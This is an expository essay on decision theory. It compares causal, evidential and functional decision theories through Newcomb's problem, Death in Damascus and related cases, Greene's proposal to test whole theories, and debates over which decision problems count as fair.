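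The opportunity defence excuses Causey every time he touches the outlet. The outlet had predicted that he would touch it, so he could only choose between a regular shock and a worse one. The defence would also excuse a lifetime of such shocks, because the number of shocks does not affect whether each choice was the best one available. However, it does not excuse every harmful habit. When Causey learns that the outlets one floor up are ordinary, he stops touching them, because there his touch causes the shock. If a theory recommended that he keep touching them, he could not blame his circumstances, since anyone in the same circumstances could avoid the shock by not touching the outlets.

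The play's second scene gives a reason for caution to the many readers who will still think that Causey is being foolish and that the defence excuses too much. Professor Evidentia, an evidentialist, tries to minimise the expected number of shocks that other people receive. She is about to shock Neutra with a stun gun. Last week, a very reliable device predicted whether she would fire. If it predicted that she would not, it made sure Neutra received twenty equally painful shocks that week. Evidentia therefore expects Neutra to have one shock in total if she fires and twenty if she refrains. Firing cannot change what happened last week and will only cause Neutra pain. When Neutra tries to tell her what happened, Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because either answer would persuade her not to fire.

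Average results favour Evidentia. Visitors whose hosts fire usually get one shock, while those whose hosts refrain usually get twenty. Elga thinks that the two situations are the same apart from inessential details, so anyone who condemns Causey for getting more shocks than the freshmen should approve of Evidentia. He admits that both characters seem irrational at first, but he suspects that the details mislead us about at least one of the cases, so he does not conclude that CDT and EDT are both wrong. For example, readers may half believe that Causey's outlets are ordinary, and if Causey took that possibility seriously enough, he should keep his hands away even according to CDT.

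Elga mentions another reply that causalists can make. Everyone should agree that someone who expects to pass many of these outlets would benefit from becoming a person who leaves them alone. Causey may be foolish for not trying to change, or for continuing to work in that building. But neither failing counts against CDT, which recommends that he change before the next outlet scans him, if he can.

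## The view that whole decision theories, not single acts, should be tested

Causalists can treat the advice to become someone who leaves Causey's outlets alone as advice about self-improvement that has no bearing on which acts are rational. Greene thinks it matters more, and suggests finding out what happens to people because they follow each theory, then judging their acts by the theory that benefits them most.

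### Experiments on paper

Decision theorists usually defend a theory by deriving it from axioms or by showing that it matches people's intuitions about cases. Greene wants them to behave more like engineers when they invent theories and more like scientists when they test them. He takes the economist Thomas Schelling as his example. Suppose two people in separate rooms must each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, so players who follow it pick at random and win half the time. Real players win much more often because a large majority say heads. Schelling thought the best rule players can find for such a game is rational, whatever its justification.

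A pharmacologist has to run a trial to learn what a drug does, but a decision theorist can deduce the results of an experiment from the description of the problem. Greene sets out three steps:

1. Describe the agent's epistemic perspective, meaning everything she believes that bears on the decision, including what she thinks depends on what.
2. Construct an idealised situation that matches this description, so that errors in her beliefs do not affect the results.
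3. Deduce how well different acts, or the followers of different theories, do on average in that situation.

People who say that one-boxers get rich have already taken the second step, perhaps without noticing. In his original description, Nozick says only that the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. To conclude anything about winnings, we must also suppose that the predictor is as good as she thinks. Greene thinks we should go by the results in decision problems that allow this step, and that we can keep other principles for any that don't.

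### What the experimenter varies

We can carry out the third step in two ways. One is to test acts, by varying the act and holding fixed everything it does not causally affect. In Newcomb's problem, that includes the contents of the opaque box, so two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing.

We test decision theories by varying which one the agent adopts and holding fixed everything that adopting it does not causally affect. This test starts when the agent can adopt a theory, normally before the prediction, so the $979,000 gap between one-boxers and two-boxers counts as an effect of their theories.

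Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene therefore thinks that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree mainly about what an experiment should vary, and that the argument over causal and evidential expected utility is a distraction. A one-boxer can agree with causalists that only effects matter, as long as she can count the effects of her theory. Evidentialists like Ahmed would run a different experiment, in which the act varies and the prediction can vary with it. That experiment also favours one-boxing, but it measures a correlation, not a causal effect.

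In the smoking lesion problem, adopting a decision theory does not affect whether someone has the lesion. Followers of a theory that recommends smoking therefore get cancer as often as they would have anyway, and they also enjoy smoking. So both causal experiments favour smoking, while an experiment that records correlations may favour abstaining.

Greene favors varying theories because he thinks it would be odd if a person's rationality kept her from her goals, as false beliefs, poor abilities and bad luck can. Once we remove differences in beliefs, abilities and luck, we might expect the most rational people to do best. Anyone who tests acts has to give up this expectation, because the people who always perform the most effective act in Newcomb's problem end up with less. A causalist may not mind giving it up, and Greene doesn't prove that she should mind. His advice is for people who already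 want to reject a theory when it leads its followers to disaster. He advises them to test theories because a test of acts will never give them that result.

### When the agent can see the money

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a test of single acts again favors taking both boxes. The agent gets $1,000 more by doing so whether or not she sees the million, and this time evidentialists agree that she should take both.

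A test of theories also gives the same result as before, but the result now counts against both CDT and EDT. If predictions are 99% reliable, people whose theory recommends one-boxing whatever they see each give up $1,000, but on average they find $980,000 more in the opaque box than followers of CDT or EDT.

To find the million reliably, an agent has to be someone who would take the opaque box alone even if she could see that it was empty. Suppose she instead follows a theory that recommends one-boxing only when the million is there. The predictor would then be right whether or not he filled the box, since she would take one box if he filled it and two if he did not. Meacham assumes that he is stingy and leaves it empty. Since the predictor occasionally makes mistakes, about one in a hundred agents who would one-box in either case will find the box empty, take it alone and leave with nothing.

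According to Greene, Arntzenius calls people who think this is rational "insane". Greene thinks they seem insane only if we assume that only acts are worth testing. But someone looking at an empty box may not see the success of others who follow her theory as much of a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

### Death in Damascus

In another case from Gibbard and Harper, a man knows that Death works from an appointment book. The book names a city for each person's last day, and a person dies if and only if he is in that city. Death filled in the book weeks ago, based on a highly reliable prediction. The man has an appointment tomorrow, and he can spend the day in Damascus or Aleppo.

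In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares consider a version of the problem in which Death predicts perfectly. The agent is in Damascus, can pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and values her life at $1,000.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Fleeing to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

Suppose she is 90% confident that she will stay. Then she is also 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus, so by CDT's formula staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. But as she becomes more inclined to flee, she grows more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. In James Joyce's version of CDT, she keeps revising her credences until the two acts are worth the same. That happens when she is 50.05% confident that she will stay, and each act is then worth $499.50. Joyce thinks she may then do either.

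Greene doubts that we can test acts in this problem. The idealised situation has to match the agent's beliefs about what her acts would cause, and those beliefs change whenever she leans towards one city. He thinks this supports Joyce's view that both acts are permissible.

Whole theories are easier to test than single acts. If the two cities are equally pleasant, nearly everyone dies whatever theory they follow, so the experiment favours no theory. If one city is more pleasant, nearly everyone still dies, but followers of some theories spend their last day in the worse city, so the experiment favours a theory that recommends the more pleasant one. In the version with numbers, the better option is to stay in Damascus, which costs nothing. Suppose followers of CDT choose by tossing a mental coin whose odds match their final credences. Death can predict the toss too, so they always die, and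 they also lose about 50 cents on average because they flee 49.95% of the time.

A difference of fifty cents is weak evidence against CDT, but Ahmed has a variant with more at stake. Both cities are now free, and for $1 the agent can buy a random coin that Death cannot predict. People who let this coin choose their city survive half the time, for an average of $499, while everyone else dies and gets nothing. So a test of theories favours buying the coin. Levinstein and Soares calculate that CDT recommends not buying it, because whatever the agent believes about Death, going to one of the cities has an expected utility of at least $500.

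Greene thinks a causalist might avoid this result. If Damascus and Aleppo rank equally, the agent still needs a way to break the tie. Her real options may then be to break it in a way that Death can predict, or to pay $1 to break it with the coin, which he cannot predict. If those are her options, the coin lowers her chance of meeting Death, and CDT recommends it.

### Predictions made before the agent existed

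If the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can affect what is in the box. People who grow up to be one-boxers would still be richer than those who grow up to be two-boxers. But Greene says that comparing them would measure the efficacy of an "agent generator", meaning whatever produced these people, and not how rational they are. Someone who could design people would have a reason to produce one-boxers, but the people themselves might have no such reason to be one-boxers.

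This limit follows from Greene's decision to count only what a theory causes, but it weakens the appeal to success. One-boxers are richer by the same $979,000 whether the forecast is a day old or a century old. Greene disregards the money when the forecast is a century old because adopting the theory did not cause it. Causalists likewise disregard it in the ordinary case because one-boxing did not cause it. In his dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene describes standard decision theory as privileging the time of decision. His own experiment privileges the time of adoption instead, and a critic can ask why that time matters more.

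The answer matters in practice to someone who first thinks about decision theory after the predictor has visited her. Under Greene's rule, the experiment starts too late for a one-boxing theory to earn her anything. FDT has no such cut-off. Levinstein and Soares think a reliable prediction depends logically on the agent's decision procedure, even if the predictor made it before she was born, so they would have her one-box whether the predictor visited before or after she first thought about decision theory.

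### Three theories designed for success

Greene calls a theory "success-first" if it aims to tie rationality more closely to how well people do. He examines three such theories and finds that each goes wrong about when or how an agent has to settle on a plan.

David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if a person who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. The blog post *Desirable dispositions and rational actions* names him as the academic advocate of asking which decision theory, rather than which decision, yields the highest payoff. Greene restates the proposal in terms of plans, so that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. But Gauthier does not say which time counts. Before the prediction the best plan is to one-box, and afterwards it is to two-box, so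 the proposal does not determine what to choose in Newcomb's problem.

Gauthier later retreated to the narrower view that carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves one better off than never having made the plan. Greene thinks this works for assurances but not for threats. Someone who promises to return a favour may still be better off after returning it than if she had never promised and never received help. But someone who carries out a failed threat usually ends up worse off than if she had never made it. If she follows Gauthier's view, she will therefore back down, and a good predictor has no reason to fear her threat.

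Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" (1990) judges a plan when she resolves to follow it, and later carries it out because it was best at that time. If she hears about the predictor in advance, she resolves to one-box and gets the million. In the usual version, however, she learns of the prediction only when she is offered the boxes. She has made no resolution, so on McClennen's theory she should take both. Other theories that require an actual commitment will have the same problem when the agent doesn't hear of the prediction in advance.

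Meacham drops the requirement. His "cohesive decision theory" tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do, whether or not she ever had the chance. A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns an act to every decision problem that she could face, and its value is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · u(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w, u(w) is the utility of w, and ic is the agent's initial credence function. Meacham prefers to understand ic as the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence, since he thinks it would be arbitrary to use whatever credences she happened to start life with. The colon can stand for ordinary conditional probability, which gives an evidential version of the theory, or for a causal connection, which gives a causal version. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to her present problem.

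Greene rejects the evidential version because it recommends abstaining in the smoking lesion problem. The causal version recommends smoking, but Newcomb's problem raises a difficulty for it. Suppose the predictor makes his forecast at noon on 1 July 2017. A one-boxing strategy can affect the forecast only if the agent is located before that moment. Applying the theory therefore requires the credence she would have, without any evidence, that it is not yet noon on that day. Greene thinks this number may be vague or impossible to specify.

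Even if the number, q, exists, it may be too small. With a nearly perfect predictor, a one-boxing strategy gains about q × $1,000,000 in expectation and gives up $1,000, so it is worthwhile only if q is above 0.001. If the forecast were made early enough, q would fall below 0.001, and cohesive decision theory would recommend two-boxing. Yet someone who adopted a one-boxing theory before the forecast would still get the $1,000,000.

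Meacham admits that his theory has some awkward results. Its evidential version recommends one-boxing even when the boxes are transparent. The theory also recommends that an alcoholic go to a bar she enjoys, even though she expects that she would drink there. Going without drinking is her best strategy, and the theory evaluates strategies as if she were sure to carry them out. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid the problem about time, but he leaves open whether it does.

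### The best theory to have and the right act

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that people who praise a theory for its followers' success have changed the subject. We can evaluate people, characters, rules and methods of making decisions as well as acts. A criterion of rightness is a standard for what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing. A chess player wins by checkmate, but one who thinks about nothing else will probably lose to someone who follows rules of thumb about openings and the value of rooks. Similarly, a utilitarian who tries to calculate the effects of everything she does may do less good than someone who almost never lies and is kind to her friends.

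CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts. If that is all they are, a person can consistently hold that two-boxing is the right act and that it would be better to be someone who one-boxes. MacAskill accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of conflating these two kinds of claim. They present FDT as a principle for how people should act, but they recommend it because its followers achieve more utility. They also suggest it would be strange if the correct theory differed from the one we would want a beloved daughter to follow.

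MacAskill replies that what he would want for a daughter depends on the world she lives in. He would hope that she followed EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer, but CDT if he knew that she did not have it. In a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory. One commenter on the essay answered that the daughter either has the gene or lacks it, and her decision theory makes no difference to her health. That is correct, but Yudkowsky and Soares had asked what it would be "great news" to hear about a daughter, and hearing that she follows EDT might be good news about her genes. Greene's version of the question avoids the gene example by counting only effects, and it avoids the burning example by disregarding problems that punish people for the theory they hold.

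MacAskill adds that none of these theories would be the best procedure for a real person, because nobody has time for the calculations. He gladly lives by rough rules instead. This is a good objection to telling people to follow FDT all the time, but a weaker objection to Greene, who tests theories on idealised agents with unlimited ability to calculate.

He proposes applying CDT to everything, so that the right act and the right sort of person to be are each the one with the best expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. He thinks defecting is the right act here, provided the other player would put the money to poor use. It may still be right to be a cooperative person, because other people can often tell what we are like and treat us accordingly.

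### Replies on behalf of testing theories

If Levinstein and Soares are right, some of the objection rests on a misunderstanding of FDT. They say that FDT tells agents which actions to perform, not which algorithm to have. The agent imagines different outputs of her algorithm only to decide what to do now. On this reading, FDT is a rival to CDT. Greene's view is also ultimately about acts, since he thinks the rational act is the one that the most successful theory recommends. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* takes a comparable approach in ethics. It still evaluates acts by their consequences but changes the decision theory used to select them.

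Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, offered a more exact standard of success. FDT is supposed to do well in expected utility according to the prior, the probabilities held at the start of the decision problem. MacAskill objects that this standard ignores what we learn. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tried both and found he prefers hummus. He says avocado is the better choice according to the prior, but he should obviously have hummus.

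Demski answers that we should use the prior to evaluate policies, which specify an act for each possible observation. Even by the old probabilities, the policy of eating whichever sandwich one turns out to like has a higher expected utility than always eating avocado. So by this standard, one should eat the hummus. Meacham defends cohesive decision theory in much the same way, since a comprehensive strategy can assign different acts to agents who have learned different things.

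The answer handles the sandwich case, where the agent's policy doesn't affect what she learns. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, her policy affects whether she sees the million, and the policy that is best according to the prior probabilities tells her to leave $1,000 behind if she sees an empty box. MacAskill can agree that this was a good policy to have and still ask why she should follow it now.

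Demski's main reply is that CDT and EDT do not recommend their own use. A follower of either theory who could choose a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT, whereas a follower of FDT would keep it. In his view, the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should pick the best acts. Distinguishing between these levels makes the argument clearer but does not refute it.

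Meacham works out when the two standard theories fail to recommend themselves. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a follower of EDT who has not yet looked would rather follow a rule that always one-boxes. For CDT he uses Satan's Apple, a case with no predictor. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, speeding up so that he makes infinitely many offers in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Taking any given piece leaves her better off whatever she does about the others, so CDT tells her to accept every time. She ends up with the whole apple and a total of −9. A rule that stopped after a hundred pieces would have given her nearly all of the apple and let her stay, and CDT would advise her to adopt such a rule before the first offer.

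If a decision theory advises people to abandon it, Meacham counts this as a prima facie reason to look for another. But it does not refute the theory as a criterion of rightness. A utilitarian who finds that she does more good when she stops calculating may still be right about what makes acts good. To move from which theory is best to which act is right, Greene and Demski need the further premise that an act is rational because the most beneficial theory to have recommends it. MacAskill rejects this premise. He could agree with them about how to bring up a child who will one day face transparent boxes. But if she grew up and saw that one box was empty and the other held $1,000, they would think it rational for her to leave the $1,000, and he would think she should take it.

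## The view that payoffs count only on fair problems

MacAskill imagines a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake. We could just as easily imagine one where they burn followers of CDT, so the example does not help compare the two theories. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every possible problem. They think payoffs can still show that one theory is better than another if we count only payoffs from fair problems.

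### What makes a problem fair

Suppose a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Followers of CDT get the money and followers of FDT do not. Another mind reader pays only followers of EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares think neither result shows which theory is better for making decisions, because the first mind reader pays people for what they would do in some other problem and the second pays them for the theory they follow.

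They informally define a fair problem as one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. (The philosopher Adam Bales has a different criterion that is also called "fair".) They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor fills the box for anyone he expects to one-box, whatever her reasons. If he instead scanned her brain, found that she followed CDT and left the box empty for that reason, they would agree that he had treated her unfairly.

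They say that FDT appears to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem, and that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair one where it loses to a rival. They do not claim to have proved this, and they admit that nobody has yet defined fairness precisely.

The idea is older than FDT. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) proposed FDT's predecessor, TDT, and discussed how to do well in "decision-determined" problems. A commenter on the forum post *Problematic Problems for TDT* sums up his test of fairness by saying that payoffs can depend on what an agent does and what others predict she will do, but not on what she is.

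### Alphabetical choosers and one-boxers

To show what the definition rules out, Yudkowsky and Soares invent "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It gives terrible advice in most problems. But its followers would get rich if a reliable predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. A causalist might say that Newcomb's problem favours one-boxers in the same arbitrary way.

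But the two predictors use different rules. Suppose the choice is between an apple and a pear, and the predictor rewards only alphabetical choosers. Someone who takes the apple because she likes apples makes the same choice as an alphabetical chooser but gets no reward. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, anyone who predictably takes one box will probably find the million, whether she follows EDT, follows FDT, or dislikes transparent boxes.

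Greene makes a similar distinction. He calls a problem "theory-extensional" if the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory, and "theory-intensional" if they do. Newcomb's problem is theory-extensional on this definition, because calling the predictor reliable means only that he probably forecasts one-boxing when the agent will one-box. A problem in which a demon kills followers of CDT is theory-intensional, and Greene disregards such problems for the same reason he disregards the trial with the poisoned patients.

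Greene's condition is less strict than fairness. The mind reader who pays people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem does not need to know anyone's theory, so her game seems to be theory-extensional, although Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude it. CDT's followers earn more than FDT's in this game. This need not trouble Greene, who suspects that no theory does best across all the problems he would count. But if the game counted, it would refute the stronger claim that Yudkowsky and Soares hope to establish for FDT.

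### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Causalists often say that one-boxers end up richer because the predictor rewards irrationality. As Yudkowsky presents their view, the predictor is like a superintelligence that pays people to believe the sky is green. A person might be glad to have that belief, but the payment would not be evidence that the sky is green.

Greene thinks the charge that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality is false, taken literally. The predictor rewards people he predicts will one-box, and he would do so even if one-boxing were rational. To reward irrationality as such, he would need a view about which act is irrational, and he doesn't need one. Greene reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as making the more careful claim that the predictor rewards an act that happens to be irrational. He advises people who judge rationality by the effects of acts to accept, without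 blaming the predictor, that rational agents end up poorer in this problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to using even the more careful claim against a new theory. We can dismiss the success of alphabetical choosers because we already know that their rule gives bad advice nearly everywhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can dismiss EDT's success in the same way, because in their view it gives bad advice in the smoking lesion problem. But FDT recommends smoking there, so its critics need another reason to dismiss its success in Newcomb's problem. They cannot just assert that one-boxing is irrational, because that is the question in dispute.

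Causalists do have an argument that one-boxing is irrational, based on an analogy with cases like the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky's version is about chewing gum. People with a certain gene tend to chew gum, and they usually die of throat abscesses. Gum itself protects against abscesses:

| | Chewing gum | Not chewing gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

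Chewers die more often than other people because most of them have the gene, but it would be foolish to refuse gum for that reason. Causalists argue that one-boxers make the same mistake by giving up a sure benefit because of something their choice cannot change.

Yudkowsky replies that even a causalist should treat the two cases differently if she can commit herself in advance. Committing to one-box before the predictor examines her would cause him to fill the box, but committing to refuse gum would not affect whether she has the gene. So something about how she decides influences the predictor but not the gene.

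A causalist can agree and still think that, once the predictor has left, she has no more control over the box's contents than over the gene. The reply does show that the gum case and Newcomb's problem have different structures, so the analogy alone cannot establish that one-boxing is irrational.

### The game against a copy

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares raise a hard case for their own definition. Fiona follows FDT, Carl follows CDT and Eve follows EDT. Someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl and Eve might win.

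Suppose the players must press a red or a green button, and the copy presses red. Then pressing red loses and pressing green wins. Since the payoffs depend only on which button a player presses, the game seems to meet the definition of fairness. Yudkowsky and Soares still find it intuitively unfair to Fiona. They would compare her result with Carl's result against a copy of Carl, but they admit they have no principled, general way to match up problems like this.

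*Problematic Problems for TDT*, by drnickbone, gives a version that is closer to Newcomb's problem. A truthful being called Omega announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if the simulated agent one-boxed. The transparent box holds $1,000 as usual. A real TDT agent treats her choice and the simulated one as the same decision, so she one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent can work out that the simulated agent one-boxed, and she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

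Another version uses ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000. Omega simulates TDT agents many times and puts the money in the box they are least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. A TDT agent does best by picking at random, which gives her a 10% chance of winning. Everybody else can work this out and take box 1, which certainly contains the money. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent's chance would fall to 0.1%.

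Commenters on the post disagree about whether these problems are fair. Some say that the agents don't face the same problem, because a CDT agent can tell that she is not the agent in the simulation, while a TDT agent cannot. If a minor change to TDT let an agent recognise that she was not the simulated one, she could take both boxes too. Others answer that the payoffs still depend only on what the agents choose, so if the result seems unfair, the definition of fairness is incomplete.

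One commenter describes a variant that treats the two theories more equally. Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxes. The average payoffs depend on what both theories recommend:

| | CDT's followers | TDT's followers |
|---|---|---|
| CDT recommends two-boxing and TDT one-boxing | $501,000 | $500,000 |
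| Both recommend one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both recommend two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The theories actually recommend different acts, as in the top row, so CDT's followers do slightly better. But a TDT agent could not gain by copying them, because everyone would get $1,000 if TDT recommended two-boxing. Another commenter points out that CDT's followers also lose money by following its advice, since they would have $1,000,000 if CDT recommended one-boxing. They do better than TDT's followers only because their two-boxing reduces what TDT's followers get too.

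So a theory can win one of these comparisons even though its own followers would be richer if it gave different advice. This weakens the case for ranking theories by whose followers end up with the most, even in fair problems. We could instead ask whether each theory's followers get as much as they could have got by following any other advice. In the coin variant, TDT passes this test and CDT fails it. A causalist would object that the test credits a theory with effects on a simulation, when no follower's choice can now change those effects.

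### When being smarter makes an agent poorer

An agent can also lose because she predicts too well. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing. One player is a human. The other can simulate the human perfectly and follows updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT that chooses in advance how to respond to every possible observation.

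The human doesn't know much about UDT but has heard that it is a powerful predictor. He writes 9, expecting his opponent to foresee this and settle for 1. The UDT agent foresees it and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. The human therefore wins $9, while the UDT agent wins $1 despite being the better predictor.

Whether the game counts as fair depends on why the human wrote 9. If he had worked out how his opponent would respond to each number, he would have been reacting to its policy, and the game would look fair. But he relied on UDT's reputation. Another agent with the same policy but no such reputation might have faced a smaller demand, so the UDT agent's payoff seems to depend on the name of its theory as well as on its behaviour.

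A similar difficulty arises in a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". The agent has much more computing power than the predictor and can run his program to find out what he put in the opaque box. If she then takes both boxes, she gets $1,000 more than she would by taking only the opaque box. But the predictor can foresee in general terms that an agent like her will do this, so he leaves the opaque box empty. A simpler agent who could not run his program would get the million if the predictor could see that she would take only the opaque box.

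People who work on these theories disagree about whether this problem is fair. One reason to call it unfair is that the predictor can follow some agents' reasoning but not others', so two agents who would both one-box may get different amounts because he recognises only one of them as a one-boxer. On the other side, we can imagine a long series of rounds in which the predictor learns from the agents' past choices. He would eventually predict any agent with a stable pattern of behaviour, however complicated her program, so only her behaviour would matter in the long run.

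Some people also defend the case because it resembles real bargaining, where a party who cannot be moved by what the other side will do may get the better deal. That is a reason to want a theory that handles such cases well, but it doesn't support the claim that they meet Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of a fair problem, which doesn't depend on realism.

### A miserable life with an FDT father

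Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, doubts that FDT's followers always do better. His *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case called Procreation, in which a man is deciding whether to have children. The man knows that having them would make his life miserable, but he would much rather exist miserably than not exist at all. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

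If the man follows FDT, he considers what would have happened if FDT had recommended having no children. His father would probably have had none, so he would probably not exist. He therefore has children and is miserable. A man in the same position who follows CDT notices that he already exists, so he has no children and lives much more happily.

One commenter argued that the case is impossible. If every ancestor's choice had to match his descendants' choices, each would have become a parent only to secure his own existence, and the reasoning would have no starting point. Schwarz answered that the father only probably chose as the son will, so a follower of CDT could exist and do better. He also said he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better in this case.

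Whether the case is fair depends on how we set up the comparison. The man who follows CDT exists because his father followed FDT, and he avoids the misery by ignoring FDT's advice. He is like the CDT agent who takes both boxes after Omega has simulated a TDT agent. If we applied Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion about the copy game, his father would have followed CDT instead. That father would probably have had no children, so few people like the son would exist. Schwarz could reply that the father in his case follows FDT by stipulation, and that a theory should give good advice to people in the son's situation too.

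### A formal definition of fairness

Fallenstein and others have tried to settle some of these questions with mathematics. They represent a decision problem as a computer program with a gap for another program, the agent. The problem program can run the agent any number of times before returning an outcome. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, it runs the agent once to decide whether to fill the box, and again to determine which boxes the agent takes. The agent knows the problem's code but cannot simply run it, because each program would then be waiting for the other to finish, so it has to reason about the problem by looking for proofs.

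The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Provability logic, or GL, is a system for reasoning about what PA can prove. Let a and b describe the actions of two agents, and let P(a) and P(b) describe the outcomes they get in problem P. The problem is "provably extensional" if GL proves that

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

In a fair problem, two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. This condition formalizes the idea that payoffs should depend on behaviour and not on the theory behind it. Each fair problem has a fixed table that pairs every available action with an outcome.

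This definition does not exclude the copy game. Drawing on drnickbone's examples, Fallenstein showed how to construct an "evil" problem for any decision theory that can be expressed in this framework. The problem program computes which action the theory recommends in this problem, then gives the second-best outcome to anyone who takes that action and the best outcome to anyone who takes a different one. The theory's followers therefore always do worse than agents who always take one of the other actions. But the payoffs depend only on actions, so the problem is provably extensional. Hence no theory of this kind does best on every fair problem.

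Fallenstein also proved a more encouraging result in November 2014, about a version of UDT called modal UDT. This agent considers the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one it looks for an action that it can prove would lead to that outcome. It takes the first such action it finds, or a default action if it finds none. The result is that for every provably extensional problem, adding a certain true statement to PA lets modal UDT get the best outcome any agent could get.

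The proof relies on the problem having a fixed table of actions and outcomes, even if the table is hard to work out. If we add the correct table to the agent's axioms, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome. Since its axioms are true, it will not be misled by a proof of a false claim about some other action.

The two results are consistent because versions of modal UDT with different axioms are different agents. The evil problem for one version gives the second-best outcome to any agent that acts like that version. A version with stronger axioms can work out what the weaker one does and do something else, but it has an evil problem of its own.

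*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* strengthens the theorem. For any rival theory in the framework and any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as the rival if modal UDT's axioms are true and let it prove what the rival does and what outcome the rival gets. It can always take the rival's action, and it takes a different one only if it proves that the alternative leads to an outcome at least as good. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff later found that adding a sufficiently strong statement of PA's consistency is enough, so the agent does not need a special axiom for each problem.

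These theorems assume that agents have unlimited time to search for proofs and that the problem program runs the agent, as a perfect simulation would. They do not cover predictors who reason about an agent without running it. Suppose one such predictor rewards an agent if and only if PA proves that the agent will press the red button, and another does the same for the green button. An agent that always presses red wins the first game, and one that always presses green wins the second. But no theory in the framework wins both, even though a theory can give different advice in the two games. A human psychologist who predicts people well is more like these predictors than like a perfect simulation, so the theorems do not apply to most versions of Newcomb's problem that philosophers discuss.

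Even where the proofs apply, a causalist can accept them without accepting that one-boxing is rational. When the problem program runs the same agent twice on the same input, it gets the same answer both times. The table for Newcomb's problem therefore has only two entries, $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. It can't include what a one-boxer would have got by taking both boxes with the contents held fixed, which is what matters to causalists.

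### An appeal to symmetry

A recent exchange on the forum LessWrong concerned whether it is reasonable to restrict the comparison to fair problems. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had argued that FDT is ill-defined and gives wrong answers in some cases. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies mainly to the second criticism, and its central example is Newcomb's Revenge, a case he had raised.

In this case a being called Omicron offers the agent $1,000, and adds $1,000,000 if it predicts that she would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. CDT's followers get $1,001,000 and FDT's followers get $1,000. The reply is that FDT's followers get less only because Omicron makes its prediction by simulating an agent who is deceived into believing she faces the ordinary problem. If the simulated agent knew that her choice might determine what Omicron pays, she would take both boxes and the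 real agent would get $1,001,000.

If we allow deceptions like this, we can also make the opposite theory win. In Newcomb's Apology, the extra million goes to people who would one-box in the ordinary problem. The same applies to payments that depend directly on an agent's theory:

| Problem | FDT's followers | CDT's followers |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
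| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| A payment only to followers of CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| A payment only to followers of FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If both problems in each mirrored pair get the same weight, the theories do equally well on each pair. Each theory's followers get $1,002,000 from Revenge and Apology together, and $1,000,000 from the two payments for holding a theory. Their payoffs then differ only on Newcomb's problem, where FDT does better. On this argument, excluding unfair problems gives FDT no advantage, because including them would not change the ranking.

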